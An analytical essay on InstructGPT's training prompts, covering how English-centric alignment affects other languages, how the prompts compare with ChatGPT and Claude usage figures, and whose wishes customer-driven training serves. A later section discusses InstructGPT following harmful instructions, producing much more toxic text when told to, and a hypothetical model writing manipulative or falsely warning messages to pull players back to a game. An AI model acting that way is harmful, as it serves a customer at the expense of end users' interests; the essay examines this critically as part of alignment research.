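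InstructGPT evidently understood the task in the Swedish prompt but mistakenly replied in English. The French prompt had asked for a story in French, while the Swedish one did not mention a language. The results could have differed for that reason, or because the model was more familiar with French. Ouyang and colleagues often noticed such English replies but did not count them.

The researchers scored only one foreign-language task, translation from French to English. They used BLEU, which gives a translation a higher score the more closely it matches a human one. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 38.9, the model trained with PPO alone scored 24.2, and InstructGPT, which also had the pretraining term, scored 34.3. The pretraining term recovered about two thirds of the points lost.

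The English prompts don't explain the whole loss, since the same training also roughly halved GPT-3's score on DROP, a reading test entirely in English, from 27.5 to 13.1. The translation test required the model to read French but write only English, so it can't measure how well InstructGPT could answer a French speaker in French.

### How training in English affects other languages

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) measured these effects more systematically. It compared open models before and after fine-tuning and preference training, using two question-answering tests in nine languages. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, the training improved results in most languages and never made them significantly worse.

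Results varied on the other test, where the model had to find an answer in a passage. The models Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine. All four main chat models in the study became worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

Ryan and colleagues attribute much of this to the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers had meant to train an English model, but 13.1% of its data was in other languages. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and Zephyr had none. InstructGPT's data was 96% to 99% English, closer to Zephyr's, so its training may have done little for most other languages.

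The researchers studied models that others had already trained, so they could not change the language of the training data alone. Tülu and Zephyr started from different base models. Starling and Zephyr shared one, so the base model is a less likely explanation for the difference between them, but their training data differed in more than language.

langid.py also gives American, Indian and Nigerian English the same label, so the share of English prompts doesn't show how much of each there was. Ryan and colleagues had models guess the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of all three. Before fine-tuning, the models were about equally bad with each group. Fine-tuning one model raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Nigerian customers who wrote only in English could therefore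 still benefit less from fine-tuning than American customers.

A reward model trained on English preferences can also work in other languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), researchers trained reward models on people's preferences among English answers from three Reddit forums, then tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. The models picked the preferred answer 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than the base language model's for simple explanations in Chinese, but no higher for science answers in Korean.

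*CroCo* (2026) relies on this kind of transfer, using a reward model trained only on English preferences to score responses in six other languages. It cites earlier evidence that such models transfer robustly. But all six were widely used European languages, such as French and Danish, so success with them would be weak evidence that the method works for Bengali or Swahili.

For *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), researchers trained separate models in eleven languages with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO that does not require human rankings. Much of the improvement in the training language carried over to the others, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved results in Chinese more than training in any other language did. Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages and more from training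 data of their own.

Researchers have also developed methods to correct the fault in the Swedish example. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on a non-English question with two answers, one in the language of the question and one in English. The training makes the model more likely to give the answer in the question's language and less likely to give the English one.

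### Language, values and the source of the prompts

OpenAI acknowledged in its blog post that training InstructGPT on English instructions left it "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people", but gave no measurement to support this. Ryan and colleagues later found a related pattern in other models, using survey questions about world affairs. After training, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but did not change significantly relative to their agreement with people in Germany or Australia. English is an official language in Nigeria but not in Germany, so the pattern does not simply follow language.

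*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) reports that a model prompted in another language does not necessarily give answers closest to the opinions of that language's speakers. Training InstructGPT on Hindi prompts might have improved its Hindi without making its answers more representative of people in India.

Much would also depend on who had written the Hindi prompts. Many studies of multilingual training translate English prompts, which changes the language but keeps the original requests. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 items from an English preference dataset into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but a question from an American legal forum is still about American law when translated into Korean, and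 a Korean user would probably have asked something else.

Researchers use translation partly because multilingual preference data is scarce. *CAPO* (2025) notes that several earlier projects had not publicly released their multilingual preference datasets. It instead used machine translations that people had corrected, treating each corrected version as the preferred response. This data contains human judgments in other languages, but every task is a translation from English.

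About four fifths of the non-English examples in Tülu's data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Requests from OpenAI's early customers, by contrast, had made InstructGPT's data almost entirely English. The mix of languages in user requests therefore depends on which users a company has.

Ryan and colleagues also found evidence that the choice of prompts can limit a reward model's influence. They had Starling's reward model score opinions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But the language model trained with this reward model did not reproduce that ranking and stayed close to other models with the same base. The researchers think preference training has little effect on kinds of questions that are missing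 from the training prompts.

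## How the prompts differ from what ChatGPT's public asks

OpenAI reused InstructGPT's data when it built ChatGPT, the chatbot it released on 30 November 2022. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the two models siblings and described training ChatGPT in almost the same three stages as InstructGPT. In the first stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue format and mixed it with the new conversations.

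The announcement contains no example of a converted prompt. Presumably OpenAI made each prompt the user's message and each labeler's answer the assistant's reply. That format suits a request for a story, but a prompt that is only the first line of a story would be an odd chat message.

"The InstructGPT dataset" is also ambiguous. It probably means the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set, since OpenAI used it for that step in training ChatGPT. Labelers had written most of that set's prompts, and if OpenAI had not enlarged it since, only 1,430 customer prompts entered ChatGPT's training this way. OpenAI collected new data for the reward model by taking conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picking one of the chatbot's messages at random, generating several alternatives and having trainers rank them. It did not say which prompts it used for PPO. ChatGPT's training clearly followed InstructGPT's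 method, but it may have used little of the customers' data.

Trainers could also write prompts of a kind that customers rarely sent. OpenAI said ChatGPT could challenge incorrect premises, which InstructGPT had failed to do when asked about eating socks after meditating. The company credited the dialogue format and did not say whether trainers had included trick questions.

By 2026 OpenAI was also using the public's own requests to help steer ChatGPT, as it had done with API customers' requests for InstructGPT. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media into a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations after software has tried to remove identifying details. The contractors write down what each user wanted and rate several responses from one to seven.

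### What the public asks

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 and took one message from each. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. They included only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually hold, not business or school plans. They also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of training or weren't logged in, as well as deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts.

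No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing by itself. These were the five topics for which the paper describes a trend:

| Topic | July 2024 | About a year later |
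|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2% | 7% |

A request counts as practical guidance if the answer depends on who is asking, and as seeking information if it doesn't. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for everyone, so a question about them counts as seeking information. A request for a training plan to suit one runner counts as practical guidance, as do tutoring, how-to questions and requests for creative ideas.

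OpenAI now publishes a monthly series of the same kind, described in its *Signals individual data* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, writing 21.4%, and seeking information 20.2%.

By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent roughly 29,000 messages a second. At that rate, ChatGPT received as many messages in just over a second as there were prompts in InstructGPT's PPO training set. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives a more recent figure of over 1 billion users.

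Much of the growth in ChatGPT use has come from messages unrelated to paid work. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that these rose from 53% of all messages in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while the others grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. In OpenAI's monthly series, about 32% of messages were for work in September 2026.

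Only 4.2% of the messages in the study concerned computer programming. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and suspect that the two chatbots attract different people. They also suggest that programmers have moved to the API and to coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Some of InstructGPT's customers may similarly have moved to Codex. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 4.6% for "coding help", though it is unclear whether that means programming alone.

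ChatGPT's early users appear to have been mostly men, since about 80% of weekly users with classifiable first names in the first few months had typically masculine ones. OpenAI reports that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Among adults who gave their age, those under 26 sent about 46% of the messages, although OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes people over 35 gaining share. Use grew fastest in poorer and middle-income countries. OpenAI found that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the richest.

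The language of their prompts is the only such information about the API customers of 2021, and it can't be compared with the languages ChatGPT's users write in. OpenAI has charted the main languages of ChatGPT's users, but only relative to each language's own share in July 2023, so the chart shows how much each language's share has changed, not how common the language is.

### Matching the categories

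InstructGPT's ten use cases and ChatGPT's 24 categories come from different classification schemes, so any match between them is rough. The ChatGPT shares below cover the whole period of the study. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, gives the shares for the main topics. Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) lists rounded shares for most of the finer categories, and the newsletter forklightning reports that editing or critiquing a text, the most common kind of writing request, makes up 10.6% of all messages.

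| InstructGPT use case | Share | Closest ChatGPT categories | Share | Main problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Personal writing, arguments and summaries, fiction | about 13% | ChatGPT's scheme has no category for advertisements |
| Rewrite and summarization | 10.8% | Editing, translation | about 16% | Some summaries count as new writing in ChatGPT's scheme |
| Open QA | 12.4% | Seeking information | 21% | Requests for explanations count as tutoring |
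| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Creative ideation | about 4% | Ideas about health or careers may count elsewhere |
| Chat | 8.4% | None | – | Every ChatGPT message belongs to a conversation |
| Classification, closed QA and extraction | 8.0% | None | – | Data analysis comes closest, at 0.4% |
| None | – | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and self-care | about 25% | InstructGPT's labelers could have put these in several categories |
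| None | – | Computer programming | 4.2% | InstructGPT's scheme has no category for code |

Nobody has sorted both collections with the same scheme. OpenAI has the old prompts and could sort them using the classifier instructions that Chatterji and colleagues published.

The sorting is also unreliable. To test the classifier, the researchers had three people label 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Mireshghallah and colleagues searched for personal data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On topics, pairs of people scored an average of 0.47, and the classifier scored 0.56 against the label that most people chose. The classifier did at least as well as a person would, but people often disagreed about a message's topic. InstructGPT's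 labelers probably often disagreed too.

### New text and edited text

Early OpenAI API customers asked for new text about four times as often as for a rewrite or a summary. Chatterji and colleagues report that in ChatGPT, by contrast, about two thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user supplied.

The two-thirds figure for edits is too high by the researchers' own definitions. They reach it by adding up editing, translation and "argument or summary generation". But they told the classifier to use that last category for topics "not provided in detail by the user", and one of their examples is a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is new text. If the whole category counts as new writing, the share of edits falls to about 55%.

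Translation is doubtful too, because the category includes questions such as how to say "Happy Birthday" in Hindi. Editing alone makes up about 38% of ChatGPT's writing requests, which is still twice the share for InstructGPT, where rewriting and summarization made up 19% of prompts in the three writing categories.

InstructGPT's figures could undercount edits, because the generation category included some requests that came with a source text, such as one for rap lyrics about a news article. For edits to reach 55% of InstructGPT's prompts, about 44% of the generation prompts would have to be mislabeled edits. Half of the generation prompts had 52 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for a text to edit, so nearly all the longer ones would have to be edits, which is hard to believe.

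OpenAI's filter for personal data may also have removed some editing requests. But even if it had removed half of all the rewriting and summarization prompts and nothing else, generation prompts would still have outnumbered them by two to one before the filtering. The customers of 2021 almost certainly asked for new text more often than ChatGPT's users do, though the published figures exaggerate the difference.

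### Questions and advice

InstructGPT's "open QA" category (12.4% of prompts) and ChatGPT's "Asking" category (49% of messages) measure different things, though they seem to show an even larger difference in how often people ask questions. Chatterji and colleagues count a message as "Asking" if the user wants information or advice on any topic. Another 40% of messages are "Doing", in which the user wants a product such as an email or code, and 11% are "Expressing", in which the user wants neither.

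"Asking" therefore includes a question about what to look for in a health plan, which an InstructGPT labeler might have called brainstorming. It probably also includes a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which could count as generation in InstructGPT's scheme.

Seeking information is a closer match for open QA, and at 21% of ChatGPT messages it is less than twice as common. One can also try to sort InstructGPT's use cases by what the customer wanted. If all open QA, closed QA and brainstorming prompts counted as "Asking", they would make up 26% of the total. Adding every chat prompt and every "other" prompt would raise this to 38%, so the share is still below ChatGPT's 49% unless many generation prompts were really questions. ChatGPT's users probably do ask questions more often, but not nearly four times as often.

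Comparing requests for advice is even less reliable, because ChatGPT's "practical guidance" category includes more than advice. Labelers marked 3.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts as requests for advice, while practical guidance makes up 28% of ChatGPT's messages. But more than a third of practical guidance is tutoring, such as "How do black holes work?", and another part is creative ideas, such as names for a coffee shop. Without these two, practical guidance makes up about 14% of all ChatGPT messages.

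Even that 14% includes questions such as how to turn off a screensaver, and it is unclear whether a labeler in 2021 would have called the answer advice. Messages about health, fitness, beauty and self-care alone make up about 6%, although some ask for facts. So the public probably wants more advice than the early customers did, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. At the volume of June 2025, though, that would be about 50 million messages a day.

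### The people and their purposes

The API's customers had mostly applied with a product in mind, while ChatGPT was free and open to anyone who wanted help with homework or dinner. This difference probably explains much of the larger share of writing in InstructGPT's data, because people who use ChatGPT for work also write more:

| Prompts or messages | Share for writing |
|---|---|
| All ChatGPT messages in the study | 28% |
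| ChatGPT messages for work | 42% |
| ChatGPT messages for work, from people in management and business | 52% |
| InstructGPT prompts (generation, rewrite and summarization) | 56% |

The gap between ChatGPT and InstructGPT shrinks by about half if we count only work messages, and mostly disappears if we count only managers and business people. These fractions are rough because the categories don't match exactly. The figure for managers also comes from a smaller group of about 40,000 users whose occupations a data company had found in public sources. Chatterji and colleagues warn that such users may not be typical.

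Among ChatGPT's users, technical help made up 37% of the work messages from people in computer occupations, against 16% in engineering and science and about 8% in other jobs. Developers asking InstructGPT for help with their own work should also have sent many code requests. They sent few, which suggests that many were testing products for other people.

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that even at work, most writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to existing text. A difference in purpose therefore doesn't explain the contrast between requests for new text and requests for edits.

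The same people can also change what they ask for. The fall in the share of work messages came mostly from existing users, and the earliest users showed almost the same trend as everyone else. Labels such as "developers" or "the public" don't capture this change over time.

### The Playground, the chat window and the API

Anthropic offers Claude both as a chat service and through an API, and publishes figures on both in its Economic Index. Comparing the two avoids some of the differences between 2021 and 2025, because both sets of figures cover the same period and the models come from the same family.

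In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of weekday conversations as personal in chat and in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. At weekends the share rose to just under 50%. Personal use was lower in the API and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The purpose of a conversation also changed what people got from it:

| Output of the conversation | Work | Personal |
|---|---|---|
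| Documents and reports | 20% | 6% |
| Explanations | 9% | 25% |

This resembles the difference between InstructGPT's customers and ChatGPT's users. API users tend to use the models for work, and people at work want finished documents more often than explanations.

Anthropic's API traffic differs from InstructGPT's data in how much of it involves coding. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were moving from the chat service to the API, and The Decoder adds that Claude Code accounts for a growing part of this shift. Coding was still the largest use of the chat service, at 35%. The share also varies with where users are. In September 2025, Anthropic found that coding made up over half of Claude's use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

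Comparing API and chat use can't show whether differences come from the users or the interface, because different people use each. Today's API traffic also comes largely from software that calls the model automatically, and OpenAI left that kind of traffic out of InstructGPT's data. Figures for automated traffic can also be unstable. PPC Land notes that the share of automated use in Anthropic's API data fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, and attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified.

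Anthropic's comparison of chat and Claude Code comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface, because the people in it are producing the same kind of thing. The requests behind blog posts and articles are similar in both. But the median conversation in chat and Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single prompt from a person.

Anthropic also rated how much users left to Claude's judgment in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and one third from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code users chose the most capable models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 remained among people using Sonnet, a mid-range model. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model, though people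 who like to delegate may instead be choosing Claude Code.

The 13 rounds may help explain why edits are so common in ChatGPT. Only one of the 13 user messages in such a conversation is the opening request, and many of the 12 follow-ups will ask for changes such as a shorter introduction or a friendlier tone. Chatterji and colleagues meant the editing category for text supplied by the user, but their classifier received the earlier messages and may well have counted requests to change ChatGPT's own drafts as editing too.

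In the Playground, a customer who disliked a draft could change the original prompt and run it again, which would have produced a second request for new text. A ChatGPT user can ask for changes in a follow-up message, which counts as a request to edit. Two people who wanted the same blog post could therefore have their requests classified differently. The study does not give separate figures for first messages, so we don't know how often this happens.

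WildChat shows that the route a message takes to the model is a poor guide to its content. Its users were members of the public talking to a chatbot, but a third party had built the chat window on OpenAI's API. Their messages were therefore technically requests from an API customer's end users, a kind OpenAI excluded from InstructGPT's data.

WildChat is also the best public record of how people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models from ChatGPT's first years. The messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied start only in May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. They also ran their classifier on 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results with the paper, so anyone can compare the two sets of messages. But WildChat's users aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT's early public, and some may have been avoiding OpenAI.

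### What the models could do

InstructGPT handled only text, so people could not usefully ask it for a picture. Requests about images and other media made up about 2% of ChatGPT's messages in July 2024. Their share jumped in the spring of 2025, after OpenAI added better image generation, then settled above its earlier level. OpenAI reports 7.8% for the second quarter of 2026, after another new image model that April. This is the clearest case of a new ability creating a new kind of request, because the category barely existed before and grew when image generation improved.

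Unlike InstructGPT, ChatGPT can also search the web. So a customer in 2021 had little reason to ask about the week's news or the price of a phone, questions that now count as seeking information.

The length limit affected editing more than other tasks. The original text and a rewrite of similar length had to fit together within InstructGPT's roughly 2,000 tokens, so the original could be no longer than about 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. A request for a new advertisement fitted easily, but a customer with a ten-page report had to edit it in pieces or not at all. The limit would have reduced the share of prompts asking for rewriting even if customers had wanted the same things as ChatGPT's users.

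Users also take time to find out what a model is good for. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in every sign-up group sent more messages over time, which they attribute partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering uses for abilities the models already had. InstructGPT's prompts come from the first year in which customers could use such a model.

Requests appear to spread across more tasks as people gain experience. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Search Engine Journal reports that in the countries with complete figures, the ten most common activities averaged 56.0% of work messages at the start of 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. On Claude's chat service, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. InstructGPT's prompts may have been concentrated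 on a few kinds of writing partly because the product was new.

### How OpenAI sampled the requests

The two sets of figures also come from different ways of counting requests. OpenAI capped the number of InstructGPT prompts from each customer and removed near-copies. Chatterji and colleagues did not cap the number of messages from each ChatGPT user, but they took only one message from each conversation. They weighted their sample to correct for the number of messages sent each day, but apparently not for the length of each conversation.

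Suppose 900 people each ask one question, and 100 people each ask for ten successive changes to a long text. In the Playground, those 100 people paste in the text every time and add a new instruction at the end.

| Way of counting | Questions | Edits | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| One message from each conversation | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Playground prompts, after removing those with the same long opening | 900 | 100 | 10% |
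| Playground prompts, after removing only those contained in another prompt | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |

The same behaviour can give a share of 10% or 53%, depending on how it is counted. OpenAI has given two accounts of how it found near-copies in the InstructGPT data, and they lead to opposite results. If it looked for prompts that shared a long opening, it may have undercounted edits much as the ChatGPT study does, which would make the comparison fairer than it looks.

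The ChatGPT sample is limited to one message per conversation, so someone who starts 1,000 conversations can contribute up to 1,000 messages. A Playground customer with 1,000 prompts could contribute only about 200 because of the cap. The ChatGPT figures therefore reflect the habits of heavy users more. People who signed up early have consistently sent more messages each, so they influence the figures by more than their share of users.

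OpenAI's monthly series gives some idea of how much such choices matter. It uses the same classifier instructions as the 2025 study and covers some of the same months, but it puts seeking information at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, compared with 24% in the study. The figures for writing are closer, at 25.7% and 24%. Search Engine Journal points to differences in sampling and averaging, but OpenAI has not explained the gap.

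So two measurements of the same service, made by the same company with the same categories, can differ by nearly six percentage points. The difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT in rewriting and summarizing, 10.8% against about 16%, is no larger than that and could easily come from the method alone. The difference in open questions, 12.4% against 21%, is only a little larger. But the difference in requests for new text, 45.6% against about 13%, is far too large to come from sampling, even if many advertisements were put in the wrong ChatGPT category.

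## What it means to train on customers' requests

OpenAI's researchers did not claim that their customers were the right people to decide what a language model should practise. In the arXiv version of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues ask "Who are we aligning to?" and name four influences on the training data. (Aligning a model means getting it to behave as some person or group wants.)

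### Four influences on the model

Paid labelers wrote the example answers and ranked the responses, following OpenAI's instructions. They agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI collected only one labeler's judgment for most comparisons, so the reward model usually learned from one person's opinion, and the data didn't show whether others shared it.

OpenAI's published information about the labelers' backgrounds comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of the roughly 40 labelers answered. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The labelers who didn't answer may have had quite different backgrounds.

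The researchers also influenced the data, through both their instructions and their choice of labelers. They chose labelers partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were best, so the labelers' preferences probably resembled their own from the start. The second group of labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they had not taken this screening test, so the screening can't explain their preference.

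Customers influenced the training through their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable", and sometimes to what the customers' end users valued. They also note that these customers, who came largely from a waitlist that OpenAI employees had seeded, did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

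### Customers and end users

A customer and an end user can want different things from the same model. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

Suppose that such a customer runs a mobile game and asks for a message that will bring back players who haven't opened it for a week. What would a well-aligned model write? Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several goals that people often treat as one. Four of them lead to different messages:

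| Goal | What the model does | The message to players |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally asks | Anything that brings players back, even a false warning that their accounts will close |
| Intentions | What the person means | A message that brings players back without making them angry at the company |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | For the company, whatever earns money; for a player trying to cut down, perhaps no message |
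| Values | What is morally right, as an individual or society defines it | An honest message, with no tricks aimed at people who play compulsively |

Gabriel finds fault with each goal. People can intend harm or act on bad information. Serving people's interests avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't settle what to do when those interests conflict. Values can settle such conflicts, but someone has to choose them, and people disagree about who has the right.

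He also considers revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. The game company could point out that players who get the message come back. But people often choose things that harm them, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click doesn't show the person benefited. It also links the pursuit of user engagement to the spread of misinformation online.

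Ouyang and colleagues say that "for simplicity" they aligned InstructGPT to "the inferred user intention". The "user" is whoever typed the prompt, which in the Playground was the customer. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. The game involves at least two people, only one of whom writes the prompt.

In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to consider harm to end users when two responses were similarly helpful but had different faults. During training, however, labelers put helpfulness to the user first. They also could not see where a response would appear, so they might not have known that a cheerful "we miss you!" was going to people who were trying to stop playing a game.

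### The argument for concern

The argument has three premises:

1. Training raises the model's average result over the prompts in the dataset.
2. The prompts reflect what OpenAI's customers wanted.
3. What customers want can differ from what end users and other affected people want or need.

It follows that training effort goes where customers' demand is, even if other people would benefit more from effort elsewhere.

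The first premise slightly simplifies the training objective, and the second is fully true only of PPO. The third is clearly possible, but it may be uncommon because companies that treat their users badly tend to lose them. Ouyang and colleagues offer the time-on-platform case as a hypothetical and don't report finding such a customer in the data.

Training on customers' requests raises two concerns. The model may get little practice at things customers rarely request, such as explaining a benefits letter to someone who reads poorly. It may also get plenty of practice at things a customer wants but an end user would be better off without, such as writing manipulative text. More varied prompts could reduce the first problem but would do little about the second, because the manipulative requests would still be in the dataset.

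### Does the training carry over to other requests?

One reply to the neglect worry is that the model learns to follow instructions in general, so it doesn't need practice at every task. InstructGPT's responses to requests about code and in other languages are some evidence of this. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a public test of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. Customers did not write those questions. (In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two people for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains.)

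Training on customers' requests can also improve a model on tasks that few customers asked for, so those tasks suffer less than a count of prompts would suggest. But not every improvement carries over. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Nobody can safely assume that the model has improved on a task without testing it.

It may also make conflict worse. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them toxic, and scored how toxic the continuations were:

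| Instruction to the model | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | No clear difference |
| Use "maximally biased and offensive language" | Much more toxic |

Training had made the model better at following instructions, whether to be polite or offensive. Ouyang and colleagues call the models' tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their greatest limitation. They left it in place partly because whether an output is harmful depends on how it is used; toxic text, for instance, can help train a toxicity detector.

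How InstructGPT treats an end user depends a good deal on who writes the instruction. A customer who wants a respectful support bot gets a more respectful one from InstructGPT than from GPT-3. InstructGPT would probably also be better than GPT-3 at making people feel guilty for logging off if a customer asked for that, although no experiment in the paper tests this.

### Do values come from the rankings?

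A second objection is that prompts only set the topic, while the labelers' rankings teach the model what a good answer is. On this view, it doesn't matter much that customers wanted advertisements, as long as labelers preferred honest ones.

Labelers do make moral choices about many ordinary prompts, including the one about the game. But they can only rank answers to the prompts they receive, and at the published rate only about 365 of the reward-model training prompts were requests for a moral judgement, or roughly nine for each labeler. A labeler with careful views on assisted dying might never have seen a prompt where those views applied.

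OpenAI selected its labelers partly for their skill in answering sensitive prompts. Candidates answered a small set of these prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. But few customers sent sensitive prompts, so labelers spent most of their time on requests that made little use of this skill.

The reward model could probably learn some of the labelers' moral views from their rankings of advertisements and stories, but a ranking is an unclear signal. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) points out that people may choose a response for its fluency, style or formatting instead of the values it expresses. If an honest advertisement is ranked first and is also the better written one, the ranking doesn't show which quality the labelers preferred. The experiment with Starling also suggested that opinions a reward model does learn may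 not reach the language model if few training prompts raise the subject.

Labelers evidently contributed to the shortage of moral questions too. They wrote most of the SFT training prompts, and that set had an even smaller share of moral questions. If each group asked for moral judgements at the same rate in both datasets, about 1.3% of customers' prompts did so, compared with about 0.2% of labelers' prompts. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded.

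### Are real requests still the best evidence of need?

That comparison and InstructGPT's win over the models trained on FLAN and T0 both support the third objection, that real requests from willing customers show what people need better than anything researchers could invent. OpenAI also told customers that it might train on their prompts, whereas most people whose writing ends up in training data were never told.

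This argument is convincing as a case against academic tasks, but weaker as a defence of relying on these particular customers, because other people have real needs too. Someone who never got off the waitlist, or who only used a customer's product, could not put a request in the dataset.

Even a perfect sample of requests would measure how often people ask for something, not how much it matters. Gabriel similarly argues that revealed preferences are good evidence only about choices people actually face, so they are a poor guide to rare but important situations such as emergencies. If one prompt in 10,000 came from someone in a crisis, the PPO set would contain about three such prompts, and the model would practise on them in about 26 of its 256,000 rounds.

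People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people with few opportunities may come to accept having little. A much milder form of the same problem would arise if customers gave up on tasks that an early InstructGPT model did badly, because their remaining requests would not show everything they wanted.

The prompts from OpenAI's customers were a good source for learning what those customers wanted, and the model got better at providing it. The problem was using these prompts as the only source in the last stage of training.

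### Choosing the people first

An alternative is to decide whose views should count and then collect data from those people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to match each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries.

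In PRISM, each participant filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to concern the participant's values, and two had to be on a subject that divided people in the participant's community or country. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of the 21 models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the best-rated model. PRISM changes both who writes the prompts and who judges the answers. Because the same person does both, nobody has to guess what the prompt's author intended.

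The instructions strongly affected what people asked about. When participants could choose any topic, they tended towards popular culture, recipes and travel. Abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict came up mainly when the researchers asked for controversial topics. Opening the Playground to everyone in 2021 might therefore have added few moral questions, because even a varied group doesn't raise many unless invited to.

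Identity had a smaller effect on topics. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between topics and participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and religion, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. But people with different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues also found that preferences differed between people even when the prompt was the same.

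The topic also affected which model people liked. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. This is evidence that prompts aren't neutral, since a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have picked a different model.

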